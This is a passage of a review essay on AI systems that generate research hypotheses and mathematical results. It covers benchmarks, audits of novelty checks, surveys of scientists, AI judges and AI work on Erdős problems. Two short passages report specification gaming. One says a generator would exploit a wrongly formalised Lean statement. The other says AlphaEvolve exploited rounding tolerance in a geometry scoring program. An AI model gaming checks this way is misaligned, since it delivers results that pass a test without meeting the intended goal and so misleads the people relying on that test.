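Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents. AI-Scientist-v2 is an automated research system, but Xie and colleagues used only the part that generates ideas. They also ran AutoDiscovery, which searches a dataset for surprising results, on 40 of the tasks. It scored 27.5% on the easy tasks and 27.1% on the hard ones, while Codex scored 47.1% and 35.8% on the same tasks. AutoDiscovery, Codex and AI-Scientist-v2 all used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the underlying model does not explain the differences between them. The added scientific workflows did not help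 here, even though AutoDiscovery made an average of 112 model calls per task. However, AutoDiscovery aims to find surprises rather than explain a whole dataset, and the test of AI-Scientist-v2 did not measure its ability to run experiments.

Claude Code scored lower on the hard tasks than a mismatched mechanism did. Xie and colleagues' definition of difficulty helps explain this. They count a task as hard if simple one-factor trends give the wrong answer in at least six of ten comparisons, so an agent that reports those trends will do badly. Agents that produced no usable answer also received the score for having no hypothesis, and each configuration of the general agents did this on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks.

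Much of the difficulty was in noticing the relevant patterns. When Xie and colleagues gave two agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions, but no new data, both scores rose by 10 percentage points. Telling the agents to keep structured notes on their findings added only about 2 points.

The benchmark measures validity but not breadth, because it compares one hypothesis with one hidden mechanism. If the visible data also fit a second mechanism, an agent that proposes the second one loses points wherever the two make different predictions. Because every mechanism comes from a published paper, a high score would show that an agent can work out a mechanism scientists have already proposed, using data chosen to include the relevant variables.

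### Why pressure for novelty can raise the yield

Asking for unusual ideas might be expected to produce fewer correct ones. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, found the opposite in a system that tests its ideas statistically. Their system, ExperiGen, looks for patterns in collections of text or images, such as what distinguishes fake reviews from real ones:

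1. A generator proposes a hypothesis that is plausible and unlike those the system has already accepted.
2. A second agent measures the relevant features, runs a statistical test and reports the result.
3. The generator refines the hypothesis in light of the result, for up to four rounds of testing in these experiments. The threshold for significance becomes stricter to allow for the repeated tests.
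4. The system adds the best-supported version that passes to its list and starts again.

Sengupta and colleagues then removed one component at a time and counted the statistically significant hypotheses.

| | News headlines | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18 | 16 |
| No instruction to be novel | 10 | 9 |
| No access to earlier findings | 11 | 10 |
| No refinement | 7 | 6 |

Removing the instruction to be novel cut the count by 44% on both datasets, because the generator kept proposing variations of the two or three most obvious patterns. Hiding the earlier findings reduced the count by about as much. The generator apparently needs both to see the earlier findings and to be told to avoid them.

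Novelty helps when a test follows because the test removes most of the additional errors. In a made-up example whose final counts match the news experiment, 50 of 100 proposals are valid without pressure for novelty, but they include only 10 different findings. With that pressure, 30 are valid and include 18 different findings. Someone who had to act on a proposal without testing it would prefer the first set. But suppose a test accepts every valid proposal and 5% of invalid ones, and the invalid ones all differ. On average, the first set then yields 10 findings and 2.5 errors, and the second yields 18 findings and 3.5 errors. The invalid share of the distinct results is 20% in the first set and 16% in the second.

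The size of the effect partly reflects how Sengupta and colleagues counted. They tested all of a system's hypotheses together in one regression, which measures what each adds to the others. Two versions of the same pattern add little to each other, so the count favours variety. But predictions on data from other sources also improved, from 79.6% to 85.1% for reviews and from 62.1% to 65.2% for headlines. The experiment covers two datasets, and "novel" here means different from the system's own findings rather than new to social science.

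The gain also depends on the quality of the test. In the US Congress, the majority party tends to use the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The phrase appeared to identify Republicans because 95% of the speeches studied came from sessions with a Republican majority. An earlier method accepted this pattern as one of its strongest findings. ExperiGen rejected it after checking sessions with a Democratic majority, where the relationship reversed.

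Prompting a model for variety can also reduce coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that makes four guesses about where a fact belongs in a large catalogue of concepts and retrieves 200 candidates for each guess. With ordinary random sampling, the combined candidates included the right concept for 73.5% of facts. Prompting for diverse guesses made the candidates overlap less but lowered this figure to 66.4%, because each guess was worse on its own.

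### Hypotheses from different providers

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a laboratory could get more varied hypotheses by consulting several models. They used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology. In one task, the models read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to infer the hypothesis behind them. In the other, they read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that would extend it. Each model answered ten times per paper and task, giving 24,480 hypotheses. The researchers then compared vectors representing the hypotheses' meanings, with 1 as the maximum similarity.

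| New hypotheses | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Different providers, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Effective number in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number in ten answers from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Effective number in ten answers about ten papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The effective numbers are Vendi scores. Replacing one model with ten raised the score by 24% for materials and 19% for biology. The score rose for every paper, but by far less than it would have with ten independent sources.

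It is less clear how much of the similarity is a fault. All the answers extend the same paper, so they share its subject and vocabulary. Ten scientists given the same paper might also produce similar proposals, but the experiment had no human comparison. It also did not score correctness, so it cannot rule out that the models agreed because some extensions are clearly better than others. Bisht and colleagues see the result as consistent with the narrowing effect of preference training, but the experiment included no base models, so it cannot separate that effect from the effect of shared pretraining data.

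### Automated novelty checks and their errors

Many AI scientists include a step that discards ideas already in the literature. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, audited seven such checks with 1,060 research proposals, all about AI. Each check received a proposal and a fixed collection of earlier papers. There were four sets of proposals:

- **400 disguised papers.** A language model rewrote each of 100 recent conference papers as a new proposal in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. The main results use 380 of them. A check should reject the proposal when the original paper is in the collection and accept it when the original is absent.
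- **400 ideas that researchers later realised.** A model generated 3,000 ideas from papers published in 2025. A second model looked for ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in later papers and none that appeared in earlier ones. It found 407, and the audit used 400. A check should accept these.
- **160 proposals with a disputed claim.** These came from conference submissions in which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions.
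- **100 hybrids.** Each combined a later-realised idea with one contribution from an existing paper.

The table shows the errors in both directions for the first two sets. ClaimNov is a new check that Liu and colleagues designed.

| Check | Disguised papers caught | Rejected although the original was absent | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
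| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 99% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

Four of the seven existing checks caught most copies but also rejected between 39% and 99% of the ideas that researchers went on to pursue. Two others rejected almost nothing. Only CoI-Agent did well at both catching copies and accepting ideas that researchers pursued. The figures for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI-Scientist-v2 depend partly on pass marks or final questions that Liu and colleagues had to add.

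A strict check can therefore remove much of a good generator's breadth. If half of a system's proposals are new and the check rejects 52% of new ideas before any experiment begins, the rejected new ideas make up about a quarter of all proposals. A check that lets copies through only makes the system repeat known work, which takes little effort in programming but may take a lot in a laboratory.

ClaimNov wrongly rejects fewer new ideas because it divides a proposal into one to four claims and compares each with similar claims in earlier papers. These comparisons show the final judge which parts of the proposal are new. When Liu and colleagues gave the judge only the most similar abstracts, it rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas instead of 1.5%. The difference matters most for work that builds on earlier results, as most science does. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the 100 hybrids, compared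 with 76 for CoI-Agent, 29 for AI-Scientist-v2 and none for Si and colleagues' filter.

The audit probably makes the task easier than it is in practice. The collections held between 20 and about 400 papers, so the checks never had to find the relevant paper among millions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the disguises and the generated ideas, and was also the judge. Other researchers published something similar to each later-realised idea within months, so that set excludes ideas that nobody else would have reached for twenty years. The audit doesn't measure how often the checks would reject such ideas.

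## What working scientists say about AI-generated ideas

Open questions have no list of correct answers to score AI-generated ideas against, so most of the evidence is the judgment of specialists. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses on the subjects of their own recent papers, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings.

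### How the survey worked

Bao and colleagues began with 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) from after 2023. Biology made up 68% of them, medicine 20%, the social sciences 9% and chemistry 3%. The team left out arXiv, the main preprint site for mathematics and computing, because its papers are common in training data and a model might recall a hypothesis instead of proposing one. The survey had three steps:

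1. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to giving away a hypothesis.
2. A panel of 26 language models, seven of them reasoning models, proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each proposed as many as the authors had.
3. The authors received five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

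The team invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 (about 6%) took part and 5,259 gave usable ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, output, citations and earlier work involving AI, but none of these directly measures dislike of AI. Respondents knew that a machine had written the hypotheses and rated none written by people, so the survey can't show whether they would have preferred a colleague's ideas.

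### Null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues counted how often people and models proposed a *substantive null hypothesis*, one whose main prediction is that an effect is absent. One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that six months of a different mix would not change those feelings. GPT-4o proposed that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 proposed that the effect would depend on how partisan the user was.

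Authors proposed a null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. None of the models proposed a null in 90.6% of the papers where the authors did. The gap remained when the models received the paper's introduction or could search the web. It also appeared in 10,000 journal articles from 2026, where people proposed a null in about 1% of articles and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

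The difference is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, at about eight papers in 1,000 for people and fewer than four for most models. The human authors also had preliminary results and laboratory experience that no prompt contained. Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting would solve the problem, but they cite evidence about AI judges, not about generators asked for null hypotheses.

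It is unclear why models propose so few null hypotheses. Journals favour positive results, so training data contain few null results. Post-training might also make models too agreeable, but the evidence is mixed. The post-trained versions of two small models proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than their base versions, while a third proposed 3% more. The shortage matters because a null hypothesis that survives testing is the kind of negative example a generator needs to be both broad and valid.

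### How varied the proposals are

Models that don't reason step by step tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models proposed more varied ones, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in spread between these and the human authors' hypotheses. They measured spread by converting each hypothesis into a vector, subtracting the vector for its puzzle, and calculating how much the resulting vectors varied.

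Each model answered once per paper, so this measure shows how varied a model's ideas are across thousands of papers. A laboratory working on one puzzle needs different hypotheses for that puzzle, and the measure doesn't show how many a model would offer. The lack of a significant difference between people and reasoning models also doesn't establish that they are equally diverse.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan found in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) that reasoning made ideas less varied. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, identified four to eight earlier works behind each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on those works. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

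| | Aims to connect separate lines of work | Combines or unifies existing approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 12% | 5% |
| Nine models | 47–64% | 23–39% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 50% / 71% | 39% / 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off / on | 52% / 59% | 23% / 31% |

People changed one specific part of an existing method more often than the models did. "Replace" was the main operation in 9% of human ideas, compared with 0.9% of the ideas from two of the models.

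The two studies can both be right, because hypotheses may differ in content but be put together in the same way. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within the same model, which isolates its effect better than comparing different models, but they tried this on only two models. Their human sample also combines ideas from thousands of research teams, all good enough to publish, so a single scientist's ideas might look as repetitive as a single model's.

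### Which ideas scientists want to pursue

To find out what makes a scientist willing to pursue an idea, Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses that each person had rated. This removes differences between generous and harsh raters. The main part of their regression is

willingness = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty + 1.28 × similarity + other terms,

where each quantity is measured relative to that scientist's own average. Similarity compares the AI hypothesis with the scientist's own hypotheses, and a value of 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction. An idea rated one point less likely to be true needs about 2.6 extra points of novelty to be equally attractive.

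The coefficient for an idea's similarity to a scientist's own work looks large because ratings run from 1 to 9 while similarity varies by only a fraction of a point. A 0.1 rise in similarity goes with a rating 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Willingness to pursue the idea rises by 0.13 points from similarity itself, and by about 0.23 when the changes in the other ratings are included. Scientists thus rate ideas close to their own work as less novel but are more willing to pursue them.

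These preferences can undo some of a generator's breadth. Suppose a model produces 50 familiar proposals and 50 unusual ones that are equally feasible:

| | Familiar | Unusual | Effect on willingness, familiar minus unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Probability | 6 | 4 | +0.62 |
| Novelty | 4 | 7 | −0.36 |
| Total | | | +0.64 |

The regression explains about 40% of the variation in willingness. If the remaining variation is random and as large as the survey implies, about seven of the ten proposals a laboratory likes best will be familiar ones. Testing only those ten would therefore reduce breadth but not eliminate it.

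Because scientists work on different things, a preference for ideas close to their own work keeps each of them near their current topic but doesn't necessarily make their research more alike. A preference for ideas that are likely to be true can lead a whole field to pursue similar ideas, if its scientists agree on which ones those are. That preference may still be sensible for a single laboratory, since failed experiments are expensive. Scientists in biology and medicine gave more weight to how likely an idea was to be true than social scientists did.

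Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI-generated hypotheses, although they rated them no lower on novelty, feasibility or probability. They may distrust AI, or they may already have enough projects. The survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they went on to study.

### Language models as judges

If specialists are slow and cautious, a developer might use a language model to choose between ideas. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the ideas using the same instructions and scale as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question, so each model's ratings explained at most about 12% of the variation in theirs. The scientists gave some ideas very low scores, while the models scored nearly everything just above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

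The judges also favoured AI-generated ideas. Two of them rated human and AI hypotheses for 5,000 puzzles. On average, DeepSeek-R1 scored the AI hypotheses 7.3 for novelty and the human ones 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.7 and the human ones 4.4. Bao and colleagues see this as a bias, but their survey can't confirm that because no scientist rated the human hypotheses.

The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The table gives the share of correct predictions on pairs that were not in the model's training data.

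| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50%. Part of the first row is below that, probably because the judge often gave both ideas nearly the same score. Direct comparisons worked better, but the judges' answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

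Bao and colleagues point out that the trained model exceeds the 61% agreement they measured between independent conference reviewers. Those reviewers were comparing finished papers, so the figures describe different tasks. A more practical advantage is that the model scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so a laboratory could give novelty more weight than scientists usually do. But the model predicts scientists' opinions of an idea, which may be wrong.

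### Rating research ideas and then carrying them out

Two studies by another team tested how well expert opinion predicts results. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the team paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text, to write one idea each. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. For each topic, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced them.

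On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61 for the human ideas, but this difference could be due to chance. The comparison favored the AI because its ideas were the top-ranked of thousands, while most of the human writers came up with theirs for the study and, on average, rated them at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The system also had little breadth, as only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas it generated were distinct.

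Reviewers often disagreed. When half of them picked out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their overall scores closely followed novelty and had almost no relation to feasibility, whereas novelty had little weight in Bao and colleagues' survey. Scientists may reward novelty when they review an idea but prefer safer ideas when they would have to do the work.

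In the second study (*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each a human or an AI idea from the first study. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
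|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas, before | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 24 AI ideas, before | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures beforehand and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The evidence that they ended up worse is weaker, because the final differences are significant on some measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but not if each project does.

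Part of the explanation is that reviewers tend to assume an untested idea will work. Some AI ideas also included expensive studies with human raters. The researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects, but excluding those projects did not change the result. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because disappointing results don't make an idea less new. Reviewers may have let the results affect all their scores, or they may have noticed similarities to earlier work once they saw the details.

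On most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out only weakly predicted its score afterwards. Expert opinion on a short proposal is therefore a poor way to filter ideas, at least in this field. Both studies cover prompting methods and a model from 2024, so either side's lead may have changed since then.

### Ideas that closely follow earlier papers

Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers from The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

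The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) copied a method or borrowed a large part of one without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents), while others could not be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

The system's own check for similarity to earlier papers had missed the copies. It discards about 1% of the system's proposals. In the audit of novelty checks described earlier, the same check rejected almost every proposal, so its strictness apparently depends on which papers it compares them with.

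The experts knew that the documents were AI-generated and were told to presume plagiarism, and the study included no human proposals for comparison. It therefore shows that ordinary review can miss copying, but not that models copy more than people do. A copied method may still be valid, but testing it again adds no breadth.

### Research plans on a fixed budget

More recent models write plans that appear feasible within a fixed budget. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight idea-generating systems 100 tasks in AI research and a budget of four graphics processors, 200 hours of computing on them, $200 for calls to commercial models, eight weeks, and 40 hours of human labelling. With a strong underlying model, all eight systems scored near the maximum for feasibility. With weaker models, such as Llama 4 Scout, their plans often exceeded the budget.

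The plans were less ambitious. No system averaged more than 1.87 out of 5 for applying an idea in a setting that required a new design.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, gave these scores, and Zhou and colleagues had no human ratings of feasibility to compare them with. But they checked its novelty scores against reviews of 600 conference papers. Its scores for the novelty of the problem and the method were within a point of the reviewers' assessments on 94% to 97% of papers. That test is lenient, because average scores were close to 3 and a judge that always answered 3 would usually be within a point. Exact agreement ranged from 43% to 58%.

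A feasible plan can still fail to answer the research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents used hundreds of hours of computing without trouble and produced minor findings, but did not substantively answer the research questions. The agents settled on unpromising approaches too soon, even though the researchers had told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but the weakness the study identifies is in choosing what to try.

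### Does AI narrow what science studies?

If scientists and models both favour familiar ideas, that preference might show up in the literature. Bao and colleagues analysed about 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that did not state a null result or hypothesis had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where more research involves AI.

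They also represented each paper as a vector. After 2022, each field's average position moved away from its 2010 position more quickly. In medicine, the average distance of papers from the centre grew briefly and then shrank, which suggests a narrower range of topics.

The timing does not show that language models caused any of this, and the data don't record which authors used a model to choose a question. Other things changed in the same years, including the volume of pandemic research in medicine. Larger datasets also make non-significant results rarer. Bao and colleagues did rule out polishing by language models as a simple explanation. When a model polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the share of null statements stayed the same.

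Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Collectively, though, they covered a narrower range of topics and moved towards areas with plentiful data.

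This finding is also a correlation. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, and AI may attract people to data-rich topics because it works best there. The study covers several eras of AI, so much of the narrowing may come from tools that analyse data rather than models that propose ideas. The study is not fully independent of the survey, since James Evans is an author of both and the survey team used the study's method for identifying AI research.

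Experiments can isolate the models' contribution. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate ideas from shared sets of papers in many fields and found that the ideas did not substantially extend the range of research. The study doesn't show what scientists do with such ideas. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed, since AI can expand what individuals can do while concentrating attention on fewer subjects.

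Bao and colleagues use a simple model to show why narrowing could matter even if AI greatly increases the number of studies. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all n studies of a question, they provide as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred studies are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and a million are worth five. Studies that use the same data, tools and models would be likely to share errors in this way. The values in the model are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far AI use raises ρ in practice. To measure AI's effect on the range of topics, researchers could randomly give some laboratories access to an idea-generating system and compare what they and the others choose to study.

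## The record in mathematics and programming, where checks are cheap

A computer can often decide within seconds whether a formal proof is correct, whereas scientists can disagree for years about whether a hypothesis is promising. If quick, reliable checks make a broad, error-prone generator useful, the benefit should be greatest in mathematics and programming.

### What a proof checker settles and what it leaves open

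Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a language model can guess freely.

Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $0.10 to generate and check. The proof then costs about $1,000 in computing. If a mathematician had to spend an hour reading each attempt, finding it would take about five years of full-time work. An automatic checker with no false positives also keeps every failed attempt out of the record, so the system stays below the contamination threshold however rare discoveries become.

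But the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so someone has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended claim. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal version leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept it as a disproof of the theorem. The opposite mistake is to write conditions that nothing can satisfy, which makes every conclusion provable. A generator that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find such a mistake, because exploiting it is usually much easier than proving the real theorem.

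Lean also does not check whether a result is new or interesting. A proof can use only the background theory that someone has already written in Lean, unless the prover formalises the rest. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave this limit as a reason for checking proofs in ordinary language instead, since only a tiny proportion of research mathematics was in Lean.

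That obstacle shrank within months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In June, according to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to a complete Lean version of the counterexample that assumed only the axioms. That account is by a mathematician who in 2025 had thought that formalising global class field theory, a large body of number theory, was a fantasy.

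### Searching for programs with a score

Many problems have no proof to check, but their solutions can be scored, for example by the size of a set or the speed of a program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a system built around such scores. One of its tasks was to find a large *cap set*, a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three lie on a line (in a geometry where lines wrap around the edges).

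The language model wrote a short function that ranked all the possible points, and a fixed program went down the ranking, adding each point unless it would complete a line. Any function that ran therefore produced a valid cap set, and the function's score was the number of points in that set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

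1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from an archive and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits.
4. The system runs the edited program on easy tests and, if it does well, on harder ones.
5. It adds promising programs to the archive and starts again.

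An archive that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with variations of one program. FunSearch divided its archive into "islands" that evolved separately, and periodically replaced the worst islands with copies of good programs from the others. AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into cells by chosen features and keeps the best in each cell. If the features are program length and algorithm type, a hundred long programs that score 95 won't displace a short one that scores 90, and a later edit may raise its score above theirs.

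Novikov and colleagues removed or restricted parts of the system one at a time and tested it on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central one. In separate versions, they started every prompt from the original program instead of from earlier results, left out the background on the problem, stopped the system from revising its own instructions, limited the edits to a small part of the program, or used only a small language model. Each change made the results worse. The experiment shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from keeping dissimilar ones, because no version kept the archive of earlier programs while removing the protection for variety.

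The full AlphaEvolve system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for a method that also extends to larger matrices was 49, from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres. The team tested the rule in a simulator before using it, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

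A scoring program can have gaps too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and found that it was good at exploiting such gaps. One geometry problem required certain distances to be equal, and the scoring program allowed for tiny rounding errors. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the program counted the distances as equal.

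### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Since 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom has kept a public database of the many unsolved problems that Erdős left behind. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems that the database still listed as open. They published the count at every stage, partly because they think people who claim that AI speeds up science tend to report only the successes.

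| Stage | Number left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | |
| Possible solutions | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier filtered them out |
| Solutions people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 12 were ambiguous |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 had fundamental flaws |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 50 solved a misread or badly worded problem |
| Apparently new | 5 | 8 had a solution in the literature |

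People had to sort through 212 responses to find five new results, or about 42 responses for each. A first group of mathematicians, most working outside their own specialities, quickly narrowed these to 27. A smaller group of specialists then examined the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

The last stage took the longest. Feng and colleagues spent more effort checking whether a solution was already in the literature, and whether it answered the intended question, than checking the mathematics. The number of new solutions fell from nine to five during this work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written in November, gives the number as four.

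A proof checker would have caught only some of the invalid solutions. If Aletheia had written all 200 solutions in Lean, using its own reading of each problem, Lean's kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed ones and accepted the other 63. But 50 of those 63 did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Even a flawless proof checker would therefore have accepted 50 of the 187 solutions that did not correctly answer the intended question, a false-positive rate of 27%.

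Some of the faulty questions were hard to spot. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75, a non-trivial problem that the database had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. More often, Aletheia used the wrong one of two legitimate meanings of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions used on Bloom's site.

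Other groups independently obtained five of the 13 results before Feng and colleagues published. One of these was a simple counterexample for problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also found, working with another company's prover. The problem turned out to resemble one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A remark in a 1981 paper had already settled problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising it. When an AI's answer matches an earlier one, it is hard to rule out that the model absorbed the idea in training, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

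The team's experts judged that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper on its own, though people and AI later generalised one into a paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American, says most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose answers have few wider implications. Many may have stayed open because nobody had given them much attention.

The funnel provides good evidence about validity but little about coverage. Nobody checked the 488 problems for which Aletheia's verifier passed no solution, so the number of correct solutions it rejected is unknown.

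A later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, used harder questions. It selected 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with $300 of computing per problem. OpenAI has since released a stronger version, so this is not a current limit, but the result does show how much a success rate depends on which problems the evaluators choose.

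### What the 2026 results say about breadth

By late 2026, AI was also solving problems that many people had worked on. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These counts do not support the idea that the AI results were narrow, settling only conjectures that happen to be false. AI could have been limited to such conjectures because a single counterexample can refute a general claim, and a computer can often search for one and check it easily.

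A large release by OpenAI on October 6 shows a similar share. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results from most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI listed 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 78 of the 372, or 21%, were counterexamples. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per published result was about $1,000 to $11,000.

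Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

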